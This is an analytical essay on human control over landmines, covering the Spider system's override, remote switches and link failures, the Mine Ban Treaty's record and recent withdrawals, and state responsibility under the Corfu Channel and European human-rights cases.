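Harbours are unusually well suited to keeping a person at the trigger because the entrance is narrow, the garrison stays for years, and an enemy can't jam a control cable, though they can cut it. Few armies in the field have these advantages.

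### Spider and its override

In 1999 the US Army began funding the development of Spider, a radio-controlled replacement for persistent anti-personnel mines. Soldiers place up to 63 control units by hand, each with six small grenade launchers facing in different directions. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider*, each unit shoots out six tripwires, and when something touches one, the unit sends an encrypted signal to an operator at a laptop, up to about four kilometres away with a relay. The operator then decides whether to fire. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Northrop Grumman picked to build improved control for networks of remote-fired grenades* reports that the operator can fire one grenade or several, or turn off any part of the field.

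Spider's original design had another mode, the "battlefield override", in which a touch on the tripwire fired the grenades without the operator. The Pentagon told Congress in 2001 that this was a software feature. America's most senior officers believed Spider would not be good enough for combat without it, partly because an enemy might jam the radio link or use other electronic countermeasures. In override, Spider was an anti-personnel mine under the Mine Ban Treaty's definition.

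The override met opposition in Congress. Late in 2005, Congress told the Pentagon to delay production until it had studied the weapon's indiscriminate effects, according to the Catholic magazine America (2006). In August 2006, Senators Patrick Leahy and Arlen Specter introduced a bill against buying any victim-activated weapon, including those that an operator could also fire (The American Prospect, 2006). The bill never became law, and the Army had already signed a contract for limited production that June. DOT&E's *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, an entry in the annual reports of the Pentagon's test office, shows that the override was still part of the system in 2006. A year later, DOT&E reported that the system still had the override, for use "if authorized".

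In May 2008 the Army's vice chief of staff announced that the Army would buy only a command-detonated version of Spider, according to Landmine Monitor (2008). DOT&E attributed the change to "congressional interest" and fiscal 2008 budget decisions. The Army therefore gave up the override under political pressure, before it had run an operational test of the version without it. An Army manager could later tell a reporter that "a person in the loop has to actually press the button" (Gourley, 2016, *US Army tests Spider 1A (video)*).

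An inspector would find it hard to tell from the outside whether a system has the override, since the tripwires and grenades are the same either way. American policy would not necessarily prevent the override's return either. The 2004 policy allowed timed anti-personnel mines, and the December 2025 policy allows them again. FCNL now again lists the United States among the countries that develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines.

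### How well Spider worked

The first tests without the override seemed to support the generals. In 2009 DOT&E found that the loss of the override and the system's complexity had reduced a unit's ability to control and fight with a Spider field. But DOT&E reported that in May 2010 soldiers succeeded in 15 of 16 missions with an operator firing every shot. After another test in late 2012, it judged Spider effective and suitable for service.

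Two things weaken that result. In May 2008 the Pentagon's requirements council had changed the casualty requirement for Spider to a level the operator-only version could reach, so the system passed a revised standard. The tests also provide little evidence about the generals' main worry. Spider worked alongside the jammers that American troops carried against roadside bombs, but in 2016 DOT&E was still recommending that the next full test of an upgraded version include electronic and cyber warfare. The results show that soldiers can run a field this way, at least when nobody is seriously attacking the radio link.

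Spider was also late and expensive. Development cost $135 million up to 2004, and in its 2005 budget the Pentagon set aside $390 million for 1,620 systems and their munitions, about $240,000 per system. A 2011 contract for 44 systems was worth $34 million, or roughly $770,000 each, though small batches cost more per system. The contracts Defense Industry Daily lists from 2006 to August 2013 total about $252 million, and those with a known or estimated quantity cover some 190 systems. The list may be incomplete, but the Army evidently got far fewer systems than it had planned. It had hoped to bring Spider into service in 2008, but partial systems went to Afghanistan in 2009 and the first full unit was not ready until June 2011.

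Scorpion was a similar weapon for use against vehicles, with munitions that an operator controlled from a distance. The U.S. Army closed the contract for it in September 2011 because it could not afford the programme, according to a later Army budget document.

### What the operator can see

Unlike a buried mine, Spider needs an operator who is awake, and usually an observer as well. Keeping two people on watch around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes six soldiers for one field. They also need batteries, and DOT&E estimated in 2010 that a platoon with 20 control units might use up to 86 disposable ones in 60 hours, at a cost of $2,400.

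The observer matters because the tripwire gives the operator little information. A signal from unit 14 means something has moved a wire there, which could be a soldier, a child or a goat. If the operator fires on the signal alone, he is in the same position as the man in Horowitz and Scharre's example, who presses a button whenever a light goes on. DOT&E found that Spider's effectiveness depended on how well the operator and the observer communicated and on clear rules about when to fire. DOT&E presented these as conditions for military success, but the operator also needs them to make a real choice about whether to fire.

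Human Rights Watch raised the same problem in 2005 about Matrix, a related system that let a soldier fire Claymores by radio from a laptop. It asked how the soldier could identify a target from far away. The Army's programme manager replied that Matrix had no tripwires and relied on optical and infrared sensors and on visual identification. The Army did not disclose the operating distance, so outsiders could not tell how much a soldier would see.

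### Approving, stopping and switching on

Armies say many arrangements have a "man in the loop" or are remotely controlled. These arrangements differ most in what happens if the person does nothing.

| The person's role | If the person does nothing | The last human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each shot, as with Spider | No explosion | Seconds before the shot |
| Can stop a shot after a warning | The weapon fires | When someone sees the warning and lets the shot go ahead, otherwise when someone last chose to leave the weapon on |
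| Switches a field on | Mines explode under whatever sets them off | When someone switches it on, or last chooses to leave it on |

Being able to stop a weapon from firing helps only if there is time to do it. A pressure fuze works in a fraction of a second, so a soldier cannot stop it once a wheel is on the plate. With a sensor 500 metres up the road, he would have 50 seconds to look at a vehicle coming at 36 kilometres an hour. That may be enough for one lorry on a clear day, but probably not for ten vehicles at night. The mine will still fire if he is asleep or busy.

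European armies are now most interested in minefields that a person switches on. Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field*, reports that the Baltic states, Finland and Poland are preparing defences against Russia in which networked anti-vehicle mines with a remote off switch are central. His example is the PARM, a German anti-tank mine from the Cold War that stands on a tripod beside the road. When a tank drives over a thin fibre-optic cable laid across the road, it squeezes the cable enough to change the light passing through, and the mine fires a warhead into the tank's side. A car can cross safely, but Sauer concedes that a heavy civilian lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre might press hard enough in one spot to set the mine off, and nobody can switch the PARM off from a distance.

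Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, imagines a successor to the old mine. Soldiers could turn it on and off by radio, and it would fire only at something with the weight, shape, heat and sound of a particular tank, such as the Russian T-72. He argues that people would have more meaningful control over it than over the old mine, because they could better foresee what it would hit and could take back control while it was active.

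Sauer is right that the new mine would be better than the old one. The sensors narrow the range of vehicles it will hit, and the switch can shorten the time it spends waiting. But neither lets a person decide whether to attack the particular vehicle on the road, since, as Sauer himself says, the mine still selects and engages the target. An operator could "retake control" only by turning the mine off before the vehicle arrived. An enemy may also be able to fool a camera, so Sauer asks whether designers should keep the cable as a backup to prevent anyone from tricking the mine into firing at a minivan.

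The off switch could still have saved the bus passengers on the depot road. When the army withdrew in the third month, removing the mine would have taken an engineer team and some risk. Turning off a networked mine would have taken a few seconds, which a commander in a hurry is much more likely to do. A switch also lets an army keep its mines off until an attack is close, and turn them off whenever its own troops or civilians need the road. Each review of whether to leave them on is a new human decision, provided that somebody is responsible for making it.

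Some switches let a person activate a weapon but not stop it afterward. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) requested money for SAVO, a rack of canisters that soldiers put in place in advance. On a command by wire or radio, the rack launches Volcano anti-vehicle mines. If nobody gives the command, soldiers can collect the rack and use it elsewhere. This is a clear improvement on laying mines weeks early, because the last human decision comes closer to the explosion and no live mine lies on the ground until an attack seems near. But once the mines have landed, vehicles set them off, and the operator has no further control and cannot choose the targets. With a 15-day timer, a vehicle could set off a mine two weeks after the operator gave the command.

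### When the link fails

Every remotely controlled weapon needs a rule for what it does when it loses contact with its operator. If it won't fire without that contact, an enemy who jams the signal can walk through the minefield. This was the military case for Spider's override, which let an operator who expected jamming set the grenades to fire on their own. The Pentagon assured Congress that the operator could "regain control of the munitions at any time", but he would need the same radio link he had expected to lose. Until the link came back, the minefield would stay live for as long as the battery lasted, which is at least 30 days.

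Links also fail when no enemy is involved. In the 2016 test of the Spider upgrade, the control computer completed only 13 of 20 three-day missions without a serious failure, or 65 per cent against a requirement of 96 per cent. The units still accomplished their missions. But if the field had been designed to go active whenever the computer failed, the tripwires would have been live for part of seven of those missions, with no operator able to turn them off. The testers also found four cybersecurity weaknesses that year. If a weapon has an override, an intruder who gets into its network might be able to switch the weapon on.

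Making a weapon fail safe also has drawbacks. Spider's control units disable themselves permanently if someone tampers with them, and in the 2010 test, 22 of 43 new units did so without being tampered with. The Army later fixed the reliability problems by changing the hardware and software. A unit that disables itself needlessly costs money and leaves a gap in the defences, but one that goes active needlessly may kill a villager. An anti-personnel weapon placed where civilians may walk should therefore be unable to fire as soon as it loses its link to the operator. Soldiers still have to collect the units, because an abandoned one may still hold six grenades even after its battery is flat and it can no longer fire. C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) points out that the Army's claim that Spider is not a landmine is true only as long as soldiers collect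 the units and an operator stays in charge.

The choice is harder for anti-vehicle mines, because brief jamming could open a road to a tank column. Sauer asks whether his imagined mine should disable itself when its link is cut, but does not answer. One possible answer is a lease, a permission that lapses unless someone renews it. The mine might stay active for 12 hours after each renewal and then turn itself off. Ten minutes of jamming would not open the road, and an enemy who jammed for 12 hours would give the defenders time to bring up other weapons. If the army withdrew and forgot the mine, the mine would be off by the next day.

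A shorter lease protects the bus better but makes jamming easier, so the right length depends on how quickly civilian traffic could return and how soon other forces could cover the road. The signal also has to come from a person who has checked the road. If a transmitter renews the lease automatically, the mine stays active as long as the transmitter has power, even if the checkpoint closed weeks ago.

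## Did banning victim-activated mines work?

Timers, fences and remote switches are meant to make mines less dangerous to civilians. In December 1997, 122 governments abandoned that approach for anti-personnel mines and signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Anti-vehicle mines remain lawful, so the ban should be judged by its effect on anti-personnel mines. However, the main casualty statistics also count anti-vehicle mines, shells and bomblets.

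### Why the negotiators refused exceptions

Governments first tried to restrict mines through the CCW. It works by consensus, so any government whose army relied on mines could block strict rules, and in 1996 the members agreed only on the limits in Amended Protocol II. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, closed a conference of 50 states in Ottawa that October by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a ban. This moved the talks outside the UN's disarmament bodies. When negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 to settle the text, they could decide disputes by a two-thirds majority, so no single government could block the treaty.

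The United States wanted an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, and an exemption for the timed anti-personnel mines that it packs with anti-tank mines in systems such as Gator. It had a serious argument for the exemption. The anti-personnel mines stop enemy soldiers from walking up and removing the anti-tank mines, and the draft treaty allowed the anti-handling devices that other armies use for the same purpose. The American mines would also destroy themselves within days. The other governments still refused. On 17 September President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day.

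Supporters of a total ban did not trust the timers, and the mines that contractors found in Kuwait suggest they were right to be cautious. A total ban is also easier to check. Apart from a small number kept for training, any anti-personnel mine in a member's warehouse is a breach, and anyone who recognises the model can report it. If timed mines were exempt, an inspector would have to find out whether the timer works, how the army sets it and how often that model fails. The US Congress's auditors could not answer those questions for American mines.

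One exception also tends to lead to others. Few armies in 1997 could afford electronic mines, and those with only cheap pressure mines would have had little reason to give them up while the richest army kept its own. An exception for Korea would have made it hard to refuse one to India or Pakistan, which face each other across a disputed border.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of charities and advocacy groups that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, also wanted to stigmatize anti-personnel mines so that even governments that never signed the treaty would be ashamed to use them. Stigma is harder to create if some anti-personnel mines are considered acceptable.

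Despite the slogan of "no exceptions", the final text exempts anti-handling devices and mines kept for training. The negotiators accepted exceptions that many of them wanted and refused the ones that mattered most to the United States. A Gator field is still a threat on a larger scale than an anti-handling device, because it endangers anyone who walks across it, not just someone who disturbs one particular mine.

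### The case for keeping them

Governments outside the treaty include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas. Most of them don't defend what mines do to civilians. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's annual report, records how some explained their votes on a 2024 UN resolution supporting the treaty. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea said they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but had security needs that kept them from joining. Singapore voted for the resolution, but said that states have a right to acquire arms for self-defence and that a blanket ban might be counterproductive.

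This argument is strongest for a country with a long land border, a much larger neighbour and few soldiers. Mines can slow infantry on ground that the country could not otherwise defend, and the defenders may need to hold out for only a few days before help arrives. Such a country also gives up more under a ban than Canada does, which had little use for mines and destroyed its stock of 92,551 in 1997.

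Egypt and Iran also object that governments negotiated the treaty outside the UN. This objection is partly about procedure, but it also reflects a real drawback of the Ottawa approach. The negotiators got a strict text quickly by proceeding without reluctant states, and that text does not bind several of the armies most likely to lay mines.

### What the parties owe and what they have done

Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and other members can extend the clearance deadline by up to ten years at a time. The state that controls the land must clear it, even if an enemy laid the mines. The table compares these duties with the record that ICBL and Global Rift report.

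| Duty | Record |
|---|---|
| No use | Good until recently, but there is evidence that Ukraine has used mines, and Thailand accuses Cambodia |
| No production or transfer | Mostly kept, though companies and individuals in Ukraine appear to be making mines |
| Stocks destroyed in four years | 94 states have finished, with more than 55 million mines destroyed; Greece and Ukraine are over 15 years late |
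| Land cleared in ten years | 32 states have finished; of the 32 with deadlines still running in late 2025, 26 had been at it for 20 years or more |

Stockpile destruction is the clearest success. Deminers worldwide destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), a summary by the British mine-clearance charity MAG. At that rate, they would need about 475 years to clear 55 million mines, the number destroyed in stockpiles. Many of the stockpiled mines would never have been laid, so the number destroyed doesn't show how many lives were saved. But destroying a mine in a warehouse requires no map, fence or search, and no guess about who will walk there in twenty years.

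Production has also shrunk. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped, including Egypt, Israel and Nepal, which never joined the treaty. This is some of the better evidence for stigma, although a shrinking export market may explain part of it. ICBL still listed twelve states as producers in 2025, and four of them (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be actively making or developing the mines.

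Clearance has gone much more slowly. The number of states with anti-personnel mines in their soil fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024. That comparison is rough because the totals depend on how the counters treat suspected areas and disputed territories. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports at least 65 states and areas with suspected or confirmed contamination. Members had hoped to finish by 2025, but only five did so between 2014 and 2025. Croatia finished in March 2026.

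Deadline extensions have become routine. Thirteen members asked for one between January and October 2025, and all except Argentina attached a multiyear plan. The only mined land Argentina has ever declared is on the Falkland Islands, which it claims and which Britain finished clearing in 2020. So at least one of the open deadlines is not evidence that mines remain in the ground.

Members released 1,115 square kilometres of land in 2024, but 80 per cent of that came from non-technical survey, in which teams interview residents, check records and conclude that the land holds no mines. This is useful because it returns land to farmers, but it removes no mines, and it means that earlier maps had overstated the problem. Deminers physically cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025, 81 per cent of it in Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq.

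The ban on use is the hardest duty to enforce, as a dispute between two treaty members showed in July 2025. Mines injured Thai soldiers on patrol near the Cambodian border, and Thailand said they were recently laid PMN-2s, a type it does not own. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and lay on its own side of the border. The treaty has no standing inspectors. Thailand sent a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General on 24 July, and Cambodia answered in October. By then the two countries had fought for four days and agreed a ceasefire. A British expert who had worked in Cambodia judged from pictures that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most, but the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor still attributes the use to unconfirmed actors, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The total ban makes PMN-2s clearly illegal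 for both countries, but it does not help establish who buried one or when.

### Who is still getting hurt

ICBL's researchers recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999, fewer than 3,500 in 2013, and more than 8,500 in 2016. The count then fell for some years, but they recorded at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, ten per cent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. At least 1,955 of them died, according to *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a report in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. About 84 per cent of the casualties were civilians.

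These totals are a poor measure of the ban because they mix weapons it covers with weapons it doesn't. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) gives enough detail to separate them for 2024.

| Cause, 2024 | Killed or injured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised mines | 2,077 | 33% |
| Factory-made anti-personnel mines | 1,540 | 25% |
| Everything else, including anti-vehicle mines, unexploded shells and bomblets, and mines of unknown type | 2,662 | 42% |
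| Total | 6,279 | 100% |

Factory-made anti-personnel mines, the weapon the negotiators mainly had in mind, caused only a quarter of the casualties. But the number they caused had tripled since 2020 and was the highest since 2011. Much of the increase probably comes from Myanmar, where total casualties doubled in 2024 and the army has laid mines every year since the first Landmine Monitor came out in 1999.

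Improvised mines show a limit of any treaty between governments. The ban covers them if a person's step or touch sets them off, whoever built them. But armed groups cannot join the treaty, and destroying an army's stock does not stop someone from wiring a pressure plate to a can of explosive. In 2024 and 2025, armed groups used anti-personnel mines in ten member states, most of them in or near the Sahel. At least 70 groups have promised since 1997 to stop using such mines, though none made a new promise between January 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 member states have not passed adequate laws to enforce the treaty at home. Some groups may improvise because factory-made mines have become harder to buy, which would make casualties from improvised mines partly a side effect of the ban's success, but nobody seems to have measured this.

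Just over half of the casualties in 2025 were in two countries that never joined the treaty, Myanmar with 1,891 and Syria with 1,602. Syria's count rose by more than 50 per cent in a year, largely because people went home after the Assad government fell in late 2024. Many of them returned to land that had been contaminated for years. Members also have many casualties, and made up 36 of the 52 countries and areas that recorded any in 2024. This is partly because membership helps heavily mined countries ask for money and expertise, which gave them good reason to join.

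The counts are uncertain. In June 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2026), the research project behind these reports, published a preliminary figure of 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025. The final figure in November was 1,146 higher. That correction is larger than the recorded increase of 650 from 2024 to 2025. The researchers can count only incidents that somebody reports, and reporting is worst where fighting is heaviest. A change of a few hundred between years therefore means little, though a fall from over 9,000 to under 3,500 is too large to be a counting error.

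### How much of the early fall the treaty caused

A ban on new mines can't by itself explain that fall, because the old ones stay where they are. Casualties drop quickly when fighting stops, or when people remove the old mines or learn which fields to avoid.

The treaty helped with clearance and education, because its deadlines gave affected countries a plan to show donors. But demining in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Mozambique began before 1997. The United States never joined the treaty but was among the three largest donors to this work in 2024, so much of the clearance would probably have happened without the treaty. Long wars also ended in Angola in 2002 and in Sri Lanka in 2009.

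The later increase supports the same view, because it came largely from wars in countries such as Syria, Yemen, Afghanistan and Myanmar. Supporters of the treaty reasonably blame those wars for the increase, so they should also credit the end of earlier wars with part of the fall.

Comparing members with non-members doesn't isolate the treaty's effect either. Of the five governments that ICBL found laying anti-personnel mines between mid-2024 and October 2025, four (Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea) were among the 31 states outside the treaty, and only one, Ukraine, was among the 166 members. But governments that expected to need mines had good reason not to join.

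The treaty was probably the main reason countries emptied their stockpiles. It probably also accounts for a smaller share of the drop in casualties, though nobody can quantify that share. Without the treaty, some of those 55 million mines would have been available for the wars that followed.

### The members that left

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawing from the treaty. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his country would leave too. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

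Finland made its announcement even though its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat. Six months earlier, it had joined its Nordic neighbours in a statement urging every state to join the treaty without delay. The treaty's withdrawal rules help explain the timing. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when armies most want mines. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave while it is still at peace.

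Some of the strongest arguments against leaving came from these countries' own armed forces. In January 2024 Latvia's military advised against withdrawal. Its commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that other weapons could achieve as much or more, that mines did little against mechanised infantry, and that watching minefields around the clock would tie up many soldiers in peacetime. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his country currently had no need to leave. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability.

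This does not prove the ministers wrong. Merilo was speaking only of the present. Kalniņš had armoured opponents in mind, but Russia has since sent more infantry forward on foot in Ukraine, and mines work better against infantry. Still, Merilo gave his view only three months before his own minister recommended the opposite. Finland did not publish the government review it completed in March 2025, so outsiders can't check what had changed. The ministers may also have wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they would rule nothing out, which is a reason to withdraw even if the army never lays a mine.

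The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that the withdrawals risked weakening the protection of civilians. Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, said the consensus against the weapon was starting to fracture, and rejected the idea that any such mine is safe. The African states that belong to the treaty said leaving undermines confidence in it. These are good reasons to value the treaty, but they don't address the five governments' stated worry, which is how to defend their borders.

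Three of the five had already indicated in 2025 that they would start making anti-personnel mines. By November 2026, Poland and Finland planned to produce millions of them, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war. In July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war with Russia ends, although the treaty has no provision for this. Canada and the UN reject the suspension, as Global Rift reports.

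A Ukrainian draft law was based on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in limited cases lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The argument was that Ukraine had accepted the ban while relying on the promise by Russia, Britain and the United States, in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, not to use force against it, and that it could no longer rely on that promise after Russia invaded.

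ICBL, drawing on an analysis by Human Rights Watch, replies that a treaty which applies "under any circumstances" and forbids reservations already takes war into account. It adds that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out the argument during armed conflict. That overstates Article 73, which says only that the Vienna Convention does not prejudge what happens to treaties when hostilities break out. The mine ban's rule on withdrawal is a much better answer. The drafters foresaw that a member at war might want to leave and included a clause to stop it, and a right to suspend would make that clause pointless.

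The legal case against Ukraine is therefore strong, but it has had little practical effect. Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, and Ukraine complains that this gives the aggressor an advantage. Ukrainian soldiers' social media posts indicate that they use such mines too. Ukraine still had old stocks that it should have destroyed by June 2010, and the United States sent it more mines in 2024. Its forces may have fired rockets carrying mines into the Izium area as early as 2022, three years before the suspension, and Ukraine says it is still investigating.

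### How strong the ban is under threat

Of the six NATO members that have a land border with Russia, all except Norway have left the treaty. No other country had withdrawn by late November 2026, when the treaty had 162 members. Danger does not always lead governments to reject the treaty, however. Lebanon joined in the same period, although Israel had invaded it in 2024. Lebanon has spent decades clearing mines, and may well judge them differently from a country that is planning to lay them.

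Diplomatic support for the treaty did not predict the withdrawals. In December 2024, 173 states voted for the yearly UN resolution on the treaty, the most ever, and only Russia voted against. All five countries that later withdrew had regularly supported the resolution. A state that sees no need for mines gives up nothing by voting for it, so the vote is weak evidence of what the state would do if it felt threatened.

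The ban did bind the five countries while they belonged to it. They destroyed their stocks, and when they changed their minds they gave notice and waited six months instead of cheating. Because the old mines are gone, they now have to build or buy new ones. If they had kept their mines and only promised not to use them, that restraint could have ended overnight. A ban that includes destruction therefore keeps some of its effect after a government leaves, at least for the time it takes to set up a factory.

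These withdrawals also reopen the 1997 argument over whether to exempt timed mines. If the negotiators had exempted them, the United States might have joined, and the five departing states might have stayed and limited themselves to mines that expire. But many more armies might also have kept anti-personnel mines for the past three decades. The negotiators' choice still looks right for the years when most members felt safe, but more doubtful on Russia's border, where an exemption might have kept states from adopting persistent mines.

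Amended Protocol II still binds all five states, so they must fence off any persistent anti-personnel mines they lay and have soldiers watch the area. Kalniņš had already cited the cost of posting those soldiers as a reason to do without the mines.

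## Who answers for harm done years after the decision?

A ban on new mines does not protect the passengers on the depot road from a mine that is already there. When their bus hits it in year five, their families may want to know which government is responsible. Courts and treaties have used four grounds for holding a state responsible: it laid the mine, it controls the ground, it knew of the danger, or it could have removed the mine or kept people away. All four apply to the same army on day 1, but by year five they may apply to different states.

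### The army that laid it

*Amended Protocol II* makes each party responsible for all the mines it has used. Article 3(2) commits the party to clear, remove, destroy or maintain them "as specified in Article 10". But Article 10 assigns clearance to whoever now controls the area. An army that has left must provide only technical and material help, and only as far as the party now in control permits. The protocol sets no amount for this help and has no provision for compensating people the mines injure. If the army refuses to help, the other state can seek consultations, but the protocol provides no court to hear the dispute.

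Disputes over Second World War mines in Egypt and Libya show that laying mines may not be enough to make a state legally responsible for removing them. British, German and Italian forces left large minefields in both countries. Libya was then an Italian colony, and Egypt stayed formally neutral for most of the war. Both governments have since argued that the states that laid the mines should pay to remove them. The moral case is strong, since neither country chose the war, but the legal case is weaker. No treaty at the time required an army to clear its landmines, and the 1907 rules on removal covered only naval mines. Amended Protocol II came half a century later, and treaties do not normally apply to acts that ended before they took effect. The former belligerents have provided maps and some money, but as aid rather than compensation.

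The Mine Ban Treaty does not help Egypt either, because it requires the state that controls mined land to clear it. Egypt has given this as one of its reasons for not joining. Britain accepted the same rule when it cleared Argentina's mines from the Falkland Islands.

### Ground and knowledge: the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed through the strait between Corfu and Albania, which the Royal Navy had swept for mines two years earlier. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and another destroyer, *Volage*, struck a second while towing her. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel, and both sides eventually agreed that these were newly laid.

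In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain's main claim before the International Court of Justice was that Albania had laid the mines itself or let Yugoslavia do it. Albania had no navy, and Britain offered almost no evidence that it had laid them. For the claim about Yugoslavia, Britain relied on a former Yugoslav officer who said he had seen mines loaded onto two ships, which left port about four days before the explosions. The judges found this evidence insufficient for so grave a charge and concluded that the minelayers were unknown.

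The judges also refused to hold Albania responsible merely because the mines were in its waters. They held that a state's control over its territory does not prove that it knew or should have known of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But control affects which evidence a court will accept. Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian soil, so the judges let it prove Albania's knowledge through circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

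Some of that evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the strait closely since May, when a coastal battery fired towards two British cruisers. When it learned of the minefield in November, it protested against the British minesweeping but not against the minelaying, although laying mines there without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Greece set up an inquiry into the explosions, but Albania didn't.

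The rest of the evidence concerned whether Albanian lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. Naval experts calculated that the minelayers would have spent at least two hours in the area, passing within about 500 metres of the shore. In January 1949 the experts sent a small blacked-out motor vessel past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night. Observers heard it at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570 metres. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

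Albania therefore had a duty to tell shipping about the minefield and warn approaching vessels. The 1907 convention did not apply in peacetime, so the judges relied on general principles. These included "elementary considerations of humanity" and every state's obligation not to knowingly let anyone use its territory against the rights of other states. Albania might have had too little time to notify all shipping if the minelayers had come only the night before, but it had time to warn the British ships. Its lookouts reported them at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion, and nobody warned them.

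The judges held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to the International Court of Justice's summary, *Corfu Channel Case* (1949). In December 1949 they set the compensation at just under £844,000, which Albania refused to pay. The two governments didn't settle until the 1990s. The judges also ruled unanimously against Britain for sweeping the channel in November without Albania's permission. An army that has left its mines in another country may likewise be willing and able to remove them but have no right to enter.

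The case is a strong precedent for a duty to warn, but it is less helpful when the delay is long. The mines had been in the water for a few months at most, and Albania was watching the strait when they were laid. A government that takes over the depot road years after the war did not see anyone lay the mine there. The best evidence of the mine is in the files of the army that laid it, and that army may not have handed them over. However, once a bus has blown up, the government can hardly deny knowing that the road is dangerous.

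### Removal and protection: three villages

The European Court of Human Rights interprets the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights as requiring governments to refrain from killing and to take reasonable steps against dangers they know about.

In Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey (European Court of Human Rights, 2006, case notes), the army had laid anti-personnel mines near a village to protect a gendarmerie post. It surrounded them with two rows of waist-high barbed wire and warning signs every 20 metres, and warned the villagers orally and in writing. Erkan Erol, aged nine, followed some sheep through the wire and lost a leg. A Turkish court blamed the boy for entering and his father for negligence.

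The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found against Turkey and awarded 30,505 euros. The army had mined pasture where young children normally grazed animals, and the rows of wire were too far apart to keep a child out. But the court refused to recognise the father, Paşa Erol, as a victim also. He was the village mayor, had never asked the gendarmes for a better fence, and had walked into the minefield himself.

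Turkey's responsibility was unsurprising because it had laid those mines. The facts were less clear in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Albekov and Others v. Russia* (2008), where the two sides disagreed about who had laid the mines. In October 2000 Vakhazhi Albekov went to collect his family's cattle near a Russian army base in Chechnya, and a mine killed him. The next day another mine fatally wounded Khasayn Minkailov, who was searching for Albekov. Nokha Uspanov then went to look for Minkailov and lost a leg. The village leader asked the base for help several times. Army engineers came on the third day and used a map of the area to reach Minkailov's body.

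The families took the map as proof that the soldiers had laid the mines. Russia blamed armed groups. The judges found the evidence inconclusive but saw no need to decide who had laid the mines, since Russia admitted knowing they were in the area. That knowledge was enough to oblige Russia to protect the residents.

Russia could have met this duty by organising a search and disabling the mines, or by marking and sealing off the area and telling residents exactly where the danger was, but it did neither. The soldiers had destroyed mines they happened to come across, which the judges considered insufficient. Russia said it had marked the minefield, but it also said its soldiers did not know where the mines were. The villagers' knowledge that there were mines somewhere in the forest did not help Russia's case, because they still had to graze their cattle there. The judges also faulted the investigation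 because no official inquiry began until almost four years after the deaths. Caucasian Knot (2008) reported awards of 35,000 euros to each of the two dead men's families and 20,000 to Uspanov's.

ECHR Blog's *Caught in Minefield* (2008) takes the Erol judgment to mean that a state must at least mark and seal off mined areas and warn people about them, and that whether it must also try to clear the mines depends on the circumstances. The later handling of the case fits this reading. Turkey paid the award in 2007 and reported better signs, repeated warnings and lessons for local teachers and pupils. According to the Committee of Ministers' *Case of Pasa and Erkan Erol against Turkey* (2011), the governments that supervise the court's judgments then closed the case, although Turkey still had mines to clear. A state can therefore satisfy the court with a good fence, but the fence protects people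 only while someone maintains it.

It is unclear how good a minefield's fence must be. In July 2003 a mine injured Erkan Sarıhan, a 12-year-old Turkish shepherd, while he was playing with it in a minefield 150 metres from his village. The army had put up wire and signs, warned residents through the mayor, and posted two soldiers who could see only part of the ground. *Euro Court finds Turkey rightful in mine zone incident*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that military investigators held his parents responsible for not telling him about the minefield. The investigators also recommended moving the watch post and adding signs for people who could not read. In December 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Turkey by five votes to two. The majority held that a boy of 12 could understand the risk, and that an army can always do more but can never make a minefield completely safe.

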